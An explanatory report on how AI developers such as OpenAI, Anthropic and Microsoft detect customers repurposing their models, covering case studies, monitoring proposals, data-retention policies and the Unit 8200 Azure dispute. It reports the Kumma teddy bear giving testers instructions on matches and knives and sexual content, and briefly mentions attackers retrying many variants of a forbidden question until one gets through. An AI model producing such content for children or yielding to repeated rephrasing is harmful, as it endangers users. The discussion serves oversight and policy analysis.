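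In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon players' stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI had sent samples of its customers' text to a data-labelling company to help detect sexual content involving children. That company used another firm, Taskup, and a Taskup contractor posted the excerpts and claimed to have details that could identify a player. Latitude, the game's developer, says it did not know that OpenAI had shared its players' text and had not given permission. Latitude took a long time to tell its players, partly on its lawyers' advice and partly, it says, because OpenAI had to approve its announcements.

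So the effort to find abusive stories exposed private ones to people whom neither the players nor Latitude had chosen. A developer that inspects customer content has to count everyone who handles the samples as part of the risk, though the exposure does not show that OpenAI should have ignored the abuse.

Latitude stopped reviewing stories by hand in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes its current approach, which is to block the model's answer rather than act against the player. The software generates several possible continuations and discards any that fail the filter. If none passes, the player sees an error message. Nobody reads private stories, and players can't be banned for what they write in them, though published stories still have to follow the community's rules.

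This approach would have dealt with most of what OpenAI objected to in 2021, since OpenAI was concerned about what its model was writing. But a company that never looks at private stories will find it harder to tell how often its filter fails, and it will not notice a player who describes the abuse of a real child.

### Project December

Jason Rohrer, a solo video game designer, opened a chatbot service called Project December in the summer of 2020, using a login borrowed from one of the API's early testers. For $5, a user could talk to ready-made characters such as Samantha, a friendly companion, or create a new one from a short description and a sample line of speech. That autumn, a man called Joshua used it to imitate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. Rohrer told the podcast CodeNewbie that he had not expected anyone to use the service this way, and that he found it inspiring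 and spooky.

Project December attracted wide attention in July 2021, when the San Francisco Chronicle published Joshua's story. Rohrer then asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that within days of the article, OpenAI told him it was worried that users could create racist or overtly sexual characters. Rohrer said the service had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". If so, a product open to anyone with $5 had run for about a year without the mandatory review.

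OpenAI gave Rohrer the choice of restricting the service or closing it, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool (NDTV, 2021). Rohrer understood this to mean recording every conversation and flagging some. He called it a gross violation of his users' privacy and refused. On 1 September 2021 he posted on Twitter that OpenAI had emailed him Samantha's "death sentence".

OpenAI did not answer a request for comment from The Register, the technology site that first reported the cut-off, so the account of its reasons comes mostly from Rohrer. He said OpenAI feared that people would ask a chatbot for advice and follow it. For example, a depressed user might ask whether to commit suicide, and the model might say yes. OpenAI also worried about a chatbot telling people how to vote. Rohrer thought it was laughable to suggest that chatbots could be dangerous. He said that his users were consenting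 adults and that talking to a machine was "the most private conversation you can have".

The worry about suicide was reasonable, especially for a service that people were using to simulate conversations with the dead. But someone in deep grief also has good reason not to want a company reading the conversation. Rohrer might have reduced the danger without keeping records by using software that detected talk of suicide during a conversation, showed a helpline number and then discarded the text. It is not known whether OpenAI would have accepted this.

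A columnist at The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI and saw nothing unimaginative in its refusal to support "yet another silly little snake oil project". A company is usually free to turn down a customer it finds distasteful. But in 2021 GPT-3 was the strongest text generator Rohrer could get, so OpenAI's decision greatly affected which kinds of conversation other people could have.

The service continued for a while after losing access to GPT-3. Rohrer had already connected GPT-J, a model whose weights anyone could download, and he ran the chatbot Samantha on weaker models until he shut it down, according to Futurism. A weaker chatbot is less convincing and perhaps less likely to influence anyone, but OpenAI no longer had any say over whether Rohrer monitored those conversations.

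### A rifle that took spoken orders

In early January 2025 a video spread online of an engineer, known as STS 3D, giving orders to a rifle on a motorised mount. He said they were under attack from the front left and front right, and the machine swung round and fired what looked like blanks in both directions. He had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets software hold a spoken conversation with a model. Tangermann notes in *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* that it was unclear exactly how the engineer had done this.

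OpenAI cut off his access. It told Tangermann that its rules ban customers from using its models to build or operate weapons, or to automate some systems that people's safety depends on. OpenAI did allow some military work. It had removed its general ban on military uses a year earlier, and had recently agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on anti-drone systems.

OpenAI also said it had "proactively identified" the violation and contacted the engineer before Tangermann asked about it. But the video was already popular on Reddit, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reported that OpenAI had seen it, so the statement doesn't show that OpenAI's monitoring of the API found the rifle. The rifle might have been hard to recognize from API traffic alone, because a command to turn left and a reply giving a direction would look much the same for a camera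 or a stage light, and people playing games often talk about being under attack.

The old review before launch might not have caught it either. By late 2021 anyone could experiment with the API freely, and OpenAI reviewed applications only before large-scale use. An engineer building one machine at home would have had no launch to submit for approval. As Gizmodo pointed out, he could also have used a freely available model. OpenAI could still make a clear case for refusing, because the engineer had published the evidence himself and OpenAI did not need to judge anyone's private conversation, as it had with Project December.

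### The Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a company in Singapore. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer group, tested it and three other AI toys in conversations of up to an hour, deliberately raising subjects that a children's toy should avoid.

PIRG published the results on 13 November 2025. Kumma explained how to light a match in the tone of a patient parent, and told the researchers where to find knives, pills and plastic bags in a house. When they introduced a sexual topic, it went into explicit detail and brought up further topics on its own, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. FoloToy's safeguards failed in the test, including on matches, which young children do ask about. Because adults steered the conversations,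 the test does not show how often a child would hear such things.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day, 14 November. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) gives that date for PIRG's announcement. OpenAI told Fox Business that its policies forbid any use that endangers or sexualises children, that they apply to everyone who builds on the API, and that "we monitor and enforce them". It did not mention in that statement noticing anything wrong with Kumma before PIRG's report. In this case, a consumer group found the problem by buying the toy and talking to it.

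FoloToy withdrew Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and promised to audit the whole range for safety, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*. It replaced its supplier in about two weeks, and by 27 November the bear was back on sale at the same price. FoloToy said on its website that the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.

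The bear may have been safer when it returned to sale. The National (2025) reported in December that, according to PIRG, FoloToy had made changes after its audit. FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped sales because of the concerns in the group's report, so the bad publicity probably prompted the changes at least as much as the suspension did.

OpenAI says it has not restored FoloToy's access, but in March 2026 PIRG reported that FoloToy was again advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggests that FoloToy's claim might be false, or that the company might have opened an account under another name or gone through a reseller. OpenAI would not explain further, so parents could not tell which model their children were talking to.

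### What OpenAI asks new customers

For a March 2026 report, PIRG researchers signed up with five AI companies to see how easily a toymaker can get access to a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

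NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reported that PIRG also found more than two dozen toys online that sellers said ran on leading AI models. Sellers said at least five of them used Google's Gemini, although Google forbids using its models in products for minors. The sellers' claims may not all be true.

OpenAI bars children under 13 from using ChatGPT but allows toymakers to use its models. It says the toymakers are responsible for keeping children away from unsuitable content. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, considers this a contradiction. OpenAI could answer that a toymaker can limit a model in ways that ChatGPT does not, such as keeping it to a few topics and filtering every reply. That is a fair answer if the toymaker has done so, but OpenAI's sign-up process gave it no way of knowing. OpenAI told PIRG that it has strict policies for everyone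 who uses the API and runs classifiers (programs that check whether text breaks a rule) to help protect minors.

OpenAI added some checks in 2025. It began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. It also introduced a safety identifier, a scrambled code that a partner can attach to requests to tell its end users apart. This lets OpenAI block an abusive user without cutting off the whole product. The usage policy it adopted that October forbids automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment unless a person reviews them.

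An identity check makes it harder for a suspended customer to return under a new name, but it doesn't show OpenAI what the customer is building. The identifier could have helped with AI Dungeon, where a few players caused the trouble, but not with Kumma, where the product itself was at fault. The rule on high-stakes decisions comes closest to addressing repurposing. If OpenAI supplied the model behind Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah, the rule would seem to forbid the final stage, in which doctors see only a monthly sample. To enforce it, though, OpenAI would first have to find out that doctors were no longer checking every renewal.

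Large partners probably get more attention. In June 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, to develop AI products based on Mattel's brands. After the Kumma report, a California state senator wrote to both companies asking how they would protect children (California State Senate, 2026). OpenAI can work closely with Mattel, but not with every small toymaker. It would also lose much more by cutting Mattel off, and Landymore asks whether it would be willing to.

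### Reviewing only the risky uses

There is a good case against going back to reviewing every application. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone gained about 17,000 customer organisations in 2023. Reviewing them all would have long delayed thousands of harmless products, and most of the reviewers' work would have changed nothing. The old review was also fairly shallow. According to OpenAI's spokesperson, applicants filled in a form and waited for approval of their idea "in concept". A form stating that FoloToy planned a friendly bear with a content filter would not have shown what the bear might say after 50 minutes or bound the company to keep the filter.

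OpenAI's high approval rate is limited evidence that review is unnecessary, because some applicants probably added safeguards in order to pass, and others may not have applied because they expected a refusal. Even if 95% of applications needed no review, OpenAI would still have reason to look for the other 5%. It could ask every new customer whether the product is for children, whether it controls equipment that could injure someone, and whether it makes medical or financial decisions that nobody checks. Customers who answered no to all three could start immediately.

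The workload looks manageable for toys. Even if there were ten times as many AI toys as PIRG found, OpenAI could buy one of each and have someone talk to it for an hour. It could also make partners pay for the tests. PIRG has asked toy companies to let outside researchers test their products before release, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and OpenAI could require this before giving a toymaker full access. Such a test would examine the product without monitoring real customers' conversations, like the brake test that Volvo could have demanded from Uber.

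This would probably have caught Kumma, because FoloToy was openly selling a toy. It would have been less useful in the other three cases. Rohrer had used someone else's login, and the engineer with the rifle might have lied or never got as far as launching a product. OpenAI already knew what AI Dungeon was and had exempted it from the usual filters. OpenAI's experience up to 2022 also suggests that any list of risky categories will leave out some uses that turn out to matter.

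Monitoring would therefore still be necessary, but it would work better if customers had declared their plans. Explicit sexual text that is normal in a product for adult fiction would be alarming in one registered as a toy. Knowing what each product was for, OpenAI could monitor a few customers more closely and the rest less. A false declaration would also give it a clear reason to end a customer's access, without a dispute over what the content meant.

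Such a review would give OpenAI more power to reject products that are merely odd. Under the 2020 rules, open-endedness counted against an application, yet it was what players loved about AI Dungeon. Delays would also hurt a one-person business like Rohrer's more than they would hurt Mattel. OpenAI could limit the damage by keeping the list of categories short, publishing what a product must do to pass, and giving reasons and a deadline for each decision.

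A customer who dislikes the questions can still go to another developer, as FoloToy did. If one developer reviews toys and its competitors do not, careless toymakers have a reason to choose the competitors. In PIRG's test, four of the five companies asked nothing about the product.

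## Detecting a change of use, and what it costs in privacy

A developer that doesn't ask its customers what they are building can try to work it out from their traffic. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed a way to do this in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020). They had in mind companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out ready-made AI for tasks like recognising objects or translating text. A customer can sign up in a few clicks without speaking to anyone. One customer may use an object-recognition service in a warehouse while another uses it for video surveillance.

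### The Cambridge proposal

The provider first gathers audit data about each customer's requests:

- metadata: when a request arrived, from which account and internet address, how large it was and how much computing it used;
- requests: the images, recordings or text that the customer sent;
- responses: what the model returned, such as the faces it found;
- by-products: data the system creates along the way, such as the string of numbers that represents a face.

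Providers bill by the request, so they already hold much of the metadata. They can condense it into a profile of each customer's normal use.

A program then compares the data with misuse indicators, which are patterns that suggest a particular kind of misuse. In the main example, a customer sends requests to a facial-recognition service at a very high rate, which may mean the customer is watching a whole population. Other indicators are many faces in one image, many different faces over time, repeated searches for the same person, and images that contain protest placards.

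Some of these indicators are much more intrusive than others. The provider can count requests from its billing records. But to notice that a customer keeps searching for one woman, it may have to store a record of her face, in which case the provider is tracking her too.

Javadi and colleagues suggest looking for anomalies to catch misuse that nobody foresaw. A customer might suddenly use facial recognition far more than before, combine it with another service for the first time, or behave unlike other customers. This method comes closest to detecting repurposing, because it looks for a change in what the customer does. But it would also flag a customer whose business was simply growing.

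After an alert, someone at the provider has to investigate. The proposal gives little detail on this step, but it stresses that the signals usually indicate possible misuse and do not prove it. An airport that compares travellers with their passport photos would also send many requests, so a reviewer would have to ask the customer or look at some of the pictures to tell it from a surveillance system.

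Providers can also limit use without detecting a change of use. In 2019 Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon's service detected at most 100 faces in an image. Such limits are crude and also inconvenience harmless customers, but providers can enforce them without looking at anyone's pictures.

Javadi and colleagues expected some customers to refuse monitoring because their work was commercially sensitive. They also thought that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a provider that monitors customers for its own purposes would probably become legally responsible for that use of personal data. For especially sensitive data, the provider would probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned, but it could not identify them without first processing the data.

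Monitoring could also increase the provider's liability. EU law at the time protected companies that passively stored other people's material, provided they did not know of anything illegal in it. It was unclear whether AI services qualified. If they did, they might lose that protection by monitoring actively, and they would have to act quickly on anything illegal they found, so a provider might prefer to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has since replaced this rule, and a provider no longer loses its protection merely for searching voluntarily and in good faith. But it still has to act on what it finds, so it still has some incentive not to look.

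### Signs that a person has stopped checking

The Cambridge indicators work best when the service does one thing. For example, the provider of a face-analysis service can count the faces it processes. The indicators work less well for a language model, because customers send it text on every subject. The most dangerous change in its use may be that a person no longer checks the answers.

Metadata can sometimes reveal a change of use. Suppose that Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah, gets its model through an AI developer's API, and that five doctors check every renewal. If each check takes two minutes, they can handle 150 an hour. If the developer then sees 600 renewals an hour, the doctors can be checking at most a quarter of them in advance. But the developer can draw this conclusion only if Doctronic has told it how many doctors it employs, because the traffic doesn't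 show that.

The timing of requests could help too. If the model drafts an order and sends it a second later, nobody has read it. This works only when the model sends the order, because if Doctronic's own software sends it, the developer sees only the draft.

A developer could also read only the standing instructions that a partner's software sends with every request. These might change from "draft a renewal for the doctor" to "approve or refuse this renewal". The instructions are customer content, and a partner may consider them a trade secret, but they don't normally contain information about individual patients. Reading them would reveal more about the product than reading a sample of patients' conversations, and would intrude on far fewer people.

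### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic both run classifiers on customers' traffic. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation as of November 2026. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. OpenAI may keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people from harm.

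OpenAI's customers can apply for zero data retention. If OpenAI approves, it leaves their content out of the abuse logs and makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. OpenAI still keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, and a person reviews it. Some features, such as file storage, also hold data because they could not work otherwise. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read content that the classifiers have flagged.

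In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gave a similar period. The company deleted API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needed them to enforce its usage policy or obey the law. By November, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company did not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. If its automated systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. It also keeps the classifiers' results for those customers. A partner with zero data retention may therefore be wrong to promise its own users that nobody stores their words.

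On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers that had zero data retention for other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question until one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

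Anthropic admitted in a risk report that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many businesses declined to use the new model, Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles.

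OpenAI previewed an alternative that August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's type and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text to support an appeal.

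Anthropic soon announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and any flags go directly to the customer's staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system was in public beta by late November. Its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

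Both systems protect customers from curious employees at the developer, but the developer's software still has to decrypt and process every conversation. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

Neither system seems likely to detect that a partner has removed a human check. Anthropic's system looks for stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The alerts that OpenAI lets customers retrieve cover data transfers, data access and destructive actions that the customer may not have intended. A company that deliberately stops having doctors read its prescriptions is doing none of these things. Even if Anthropic's software flagged the change, the alert would go to the company that made the change. OpenAI would at least learn the category of the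 alert and could act on it.

### Who can read prompts sent through a cloud company

When a partner buys a model through a cloud company, the right to inspect the partner's prompts may belong to the cloud company, the developer or neither. Who holds that right, if anyone, can depend on which of two similarly named products the partner chose.

| What the partner buys | Who holds any retained text | Who may read it |
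|---|---|---|
| Claude directly from Anthropic, through Claude Platform on AWS, in Microsoft Foundry, or in the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, mainly after an automated flag |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud | Amazon or Google | Depends on Amazon's or Google's terms |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure (2025 terms) | Microsoft | Authorised Microsoft employees, after an automated flag |

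Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models applies on every cloud, but on Bedrock and the Google-managed service the text stays with the cloud company. Pogorelec reports that the cloud company also runs the new safeguards on those two services.

Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, says that when customers use OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft keeps their text for up to 30 days and OpenAI has no access to it. Authorised Microsoft employees can review flagged prompts from secure workstations after a manager approves each request. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. Microsoft does not conduct human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring. According to Microsoft Q&A, the company's help forum, this approval is also the only way to get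 zero data retention on Azure.

UpDoc, the diabetes company, reportedly used GPT-4 through Azure. Under that arrangement, Microsoft's staff might have seen a flagged conversation about insulin, but OpenAI's staff could not, so OpenAI would have had to rely on Microsoft to notice a change in how UpDoc used the model. On a classified military network, a developer may see neither content nor metadata.

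This arrangement also reduces the risk of leaks, since every company with access to the text could leak it. If a partner already stores its patients' records with Microsoft, sending prompts there doesn't expose them to another company. A reseller could tell the developer that an account's use had changed, and perhaps how, without sharing any conversations.

### Looking at patterns with Clio

Anthropic also built a tool for studying how people use Claude without having employees read millions of conversations. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, compares it to Google Trends, which shows what the public is searching for but not what any one person typed.

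*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries of this kind, describes how Clio works. A language model briefly describes each conversation, including what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and removes groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. A model summarizes each remaining group, and another checks each summary for leaks and grades it from 1, for one with names or locations, to 5, for one with only general details.

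The final check is useful, but the language model that does it may overlook the same personal details as the model that wrote the descriptions. A summary can also identify someone without naming them. For example, "Employees of a small Utah clinic asking about a colleague's overdose" would identify the colleague to anyone who worked there.

Clio could show a developer that more customers were using its model for prescriptions. But like Anthropic's survey of tool calls, it leaves out small groups, so it would probably miss a single customer that had stopped using doctors. Anthropic could lower the minimum group size to see rarer uses, but each summary would then describe fewer people and be easier to trace to them.

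A tool like this is therefore better for deciding what to ask customers about than for catching a particular customer. For example, OpenAI might have noticed the medical spam on GPT-3 earlier with regular summaries of its traffic.

### Ninety true alarms and 999 false ones

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent customers if the forbidden use is rare. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 customers and that 100 of them have moved to a forbidden high-stakes use, such as prescribing without a doctor. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 violators and 999 innocent customers, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags would be correct.

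If one employee spent an hour on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 27 weeks. If the developer suspended everyone it flagged, it would cut off 11 innocent customers for every guilty one.

A second check can improve these figures greatly, but only if it uses different evidence. Suppose the developer asks each flagged customer for records showing who approves the model's output, and this check also confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent customers. That would leave 81 true alarms and about 10 false ones. A second classifier reading the same text would probably repeat many of the first classifier's mistakes. If it cleared only half of the innocent customers, about 500 false alarms would remain.

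| | Real cases flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| With a second check on separate evidence | 81 | 10 | 89% | 19 |
| With a second classifier reading the same text | 81 | 500 | 14% | 19 |

Either kind of second check misses nine more real cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer does next. If the developer only asks a polite question, 8% may be good enough, since an innocent customer loses a few minutes answering it. Even 89% seems low for ending a customer's access, because about one in nine of those cut off would be innocent. Developers can also take steps in between. For example, Anthropic prepared a way to disable its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, for accounts that show signs of misuse.

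The developer can also monitor fewer customers. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 have declared that they work in medicine, lending or hiring, and that these customers account for 80 of the 100 forbidden uses. If the developer runs the first detector only on this group, it finds 72 real cases and flags 49 innocent customers, so about 60% of its flags are right. It misses 28 cases instead of 10, but the other 95,000 customers are not monitored this way.

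### Who loses privacy

The partner must agree to the monitoring and can refuse or negotiate, but monitoring still puts its business plans, source code and clients' confidential information at risk. Customers told Anthropic that having one more company store their data meant notifying all their clients and rewriting contracts. Some are also bound by strict rules on who may see legal or medical material, and they wanted their own trained staff to review any flags.

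End users, such as the players of AI Dungeon or the mourners on Project December, usually have no say in the monitoring and may not know which developer supplies the model. A patient who tells a chatbot about a drinking problem has accepted the clinic's terms, probably without reading them. But end users are also the most likely to suffer if a partner removes a safeguard, so a patient might accept some monitoring of the clinic in return for safer prescriptions.

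Third parties who appear in the data are worse off. A patient may mention a husband's affair, and a manager may paste in a complaint that names three employees. The third parties have not agreed to anything, cannot avoid the service, and often gain nothing from the monitoring. In the Cambridge example, they are the people in the crowd whose faces a customer uploads.

Stored text can also reach people the developer never meant to see it. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI's policy is to remove API content from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep that content. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention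 Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether someone suing the developer could obtain logs that a customer stores for the developer's software to scan.

### Finding out without reading conversations

The simplest alternative is a contract that requires a partner to tell the developer before it removes a human check, extends the product to children, or lets the model act where it used to only advise. The developer could learn of the change from a one-page notice, without reading anyone's conversations. Doctronic already sends Utah monthly figures, so sending a copy to its model supplier would take little extra work.

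Anthropic already asks for declarations from security professionals who want wider access to its models. Its safeguards block some security work because attackers do similar things, so it lets professionals apply for an exception. Applicants are asked to verify who they are, describe their work, and attest to the security controls that their level of access requires. A similar programme in medicine could ask a clinic to state which decisions the model makes and who reviews them, and to apply again if either changed.

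A contractual duty to report new uses is useful even though a dishonest partner will ignore it and a careless one may forget. A partner that doesn't report a change breaches the contract, which gives the developer grounds to act if it learns of the change from a newspaper. Business records such as invoices and support requests can also reveal a change. Microsoft relied on its own records, without reading customer content, when it investigated an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud.

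The partner could also keep the evidence itself. In Anthropic's new system the partner stores whole conversations, but detecting a change of use requires a much smaller log of what the model proposed, who approved it and when. In a hospital, the log would show that Dr Lee approved 40 renewals between 9 and 10 o'clock, but not why the patients needed them. Forty approvals in one minute would also reveal that the doctor was clicking without reading, which the developer could not see from the API.

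Someone has to check that the log is accurate, and an outside auditor could do this with few records. Suppose Doctronic reports that a doctor approves every renewal in advance, but 5% actually go out unread. An auditor who picks 60 renewals at random and compares them with the doctors' own accounts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that nobody read. The auditor would see details of 60 patients, and the developer would see only the result. A classifier would have to process every patient's conversation and might still miss the change.

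A two-person company may not be able to afford an audit. A partner that pays for its own audit may choose a lenient auditor, so the developer or a regulator should make the choice. A partner willing to forge its doctors' approvals can probably fool a brief audit. Reading content is most useful against customers who lie about what they are doing, such as the attackers that OpenAI and Anthropic built their new systems to catch. Most partners that automate a little more each year are not hiding it, and a developer can learn more by asking them.

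## Microsoft and the Israeli military's Unit 8200

Some customers do secret work and will not tell a supplier what it is. One is Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military. In August 2025 journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft investigated without opening the stored files, and seven weeks after the report it switched off some of the services the unit used.

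Microsoft provided cloud and AI services to a customer, so its position differed in part from that of a model developer with a business partner. The dispute was mainly about storage, though it also involved the AI services. But like many developers, Microsoft had rules about what customers could do and had promised not to read their content.

### From suspects to a whole population

The Guardian published its report on 6 August 2025. It had worked with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, which published its own version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The journalists interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained internal Microsoft documents.

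By their account, the project began in late 2021, when the head of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit had been storing the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and Azure allowed it to store those of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the military plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

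The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. That is enough for about 200 million hours of audio, but it was unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, and some of it may not have been audio.

It is disputed whether this was a new use of Azure or the plan from the start. Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. But according to the leaked documents, the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data, including top-secret material, to Azure. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and could easily guess what they were. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to ask, since in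 2023 it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

The Israeli military told the journalists that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and followed international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statements that it sells cloud services to Israel's defence ministry and that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands.

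### Two reviews with different results

Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology once. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. That May, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. It said they had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service.

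Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But neither limit explains why the first review missed the recordings, which were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers.

On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a second review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had examined business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither Microsoft nor the outside firms opened the ministry's content.

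A cloud provider's bills typically show how much data a customer stores, where it is stored, and which tools the customer runs. Employees who manage a large customer's account also write to each other about what the customer wants, and their messages may describe the purpose of files they have never seen.

| Type of record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and usage figures | Volume, location and services used | What the files contain |
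| Contracts and project documents | What the customer said it planned | What the customer actually did |
| Employees' emails and messages | What staff knew or suspected | What the customer kept from them |

Microsoft has not said which records mattered most to the review. On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It discussed the decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft has not reported how the ministry replied.

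This method could not establish whose voices were in the recordings, or whether anyone had used a call to choose a target. Smith did not say outright that the ministry had broken the terms. But a supplier needs less proof to stop selling a service than a court needs to convict, and Microsoft had heard the customer's side. The weakness of this procedure is that an innocent intelligence agency may be unable to clear itself without revealing secrets.

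The second review used much the same kinds of evidence as the first, so access to content cannot explain the different results. The Guardian's allegations were more precise, so the investigators knew which unit, data centres and type of file to look for. Microsoft may also have asked too narrow a question the first time. Its May statement dealt mainly with whether its technology had helped to target or harm people, and an email about storing audio files might not have seemed relevant.

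Microsoft's own staff may also not have told its head office everything. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had investigated a claim that its Israeli managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used its systems. The head of Microsoft Israel and several managers in its governance department left, and Microsoft France took over the office temporarily. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

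### The data had already moved

The recordings were probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's report that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the unit's data and that the data was hastily moved after the story appeared. Sources said it might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment.

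The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has accused Microsoft of helping with the data transfer. Its complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator includes screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. According to the Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the screenshots allegedly show Microsoft raising the limits on how much data the ministry could transfer at once. The transfer allegedly began the day after the Guardian's report. The council argues that Microsoft started its review only when the evidence was out of European regulators' reach.

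Microsoft replied that customers own their data, and that the transfer was this customer's choice and had not impeded the investigation. The last claim is plausible, because Microsoft never intended to open the files. But the transfer may have kept a regulator from inspecting them.

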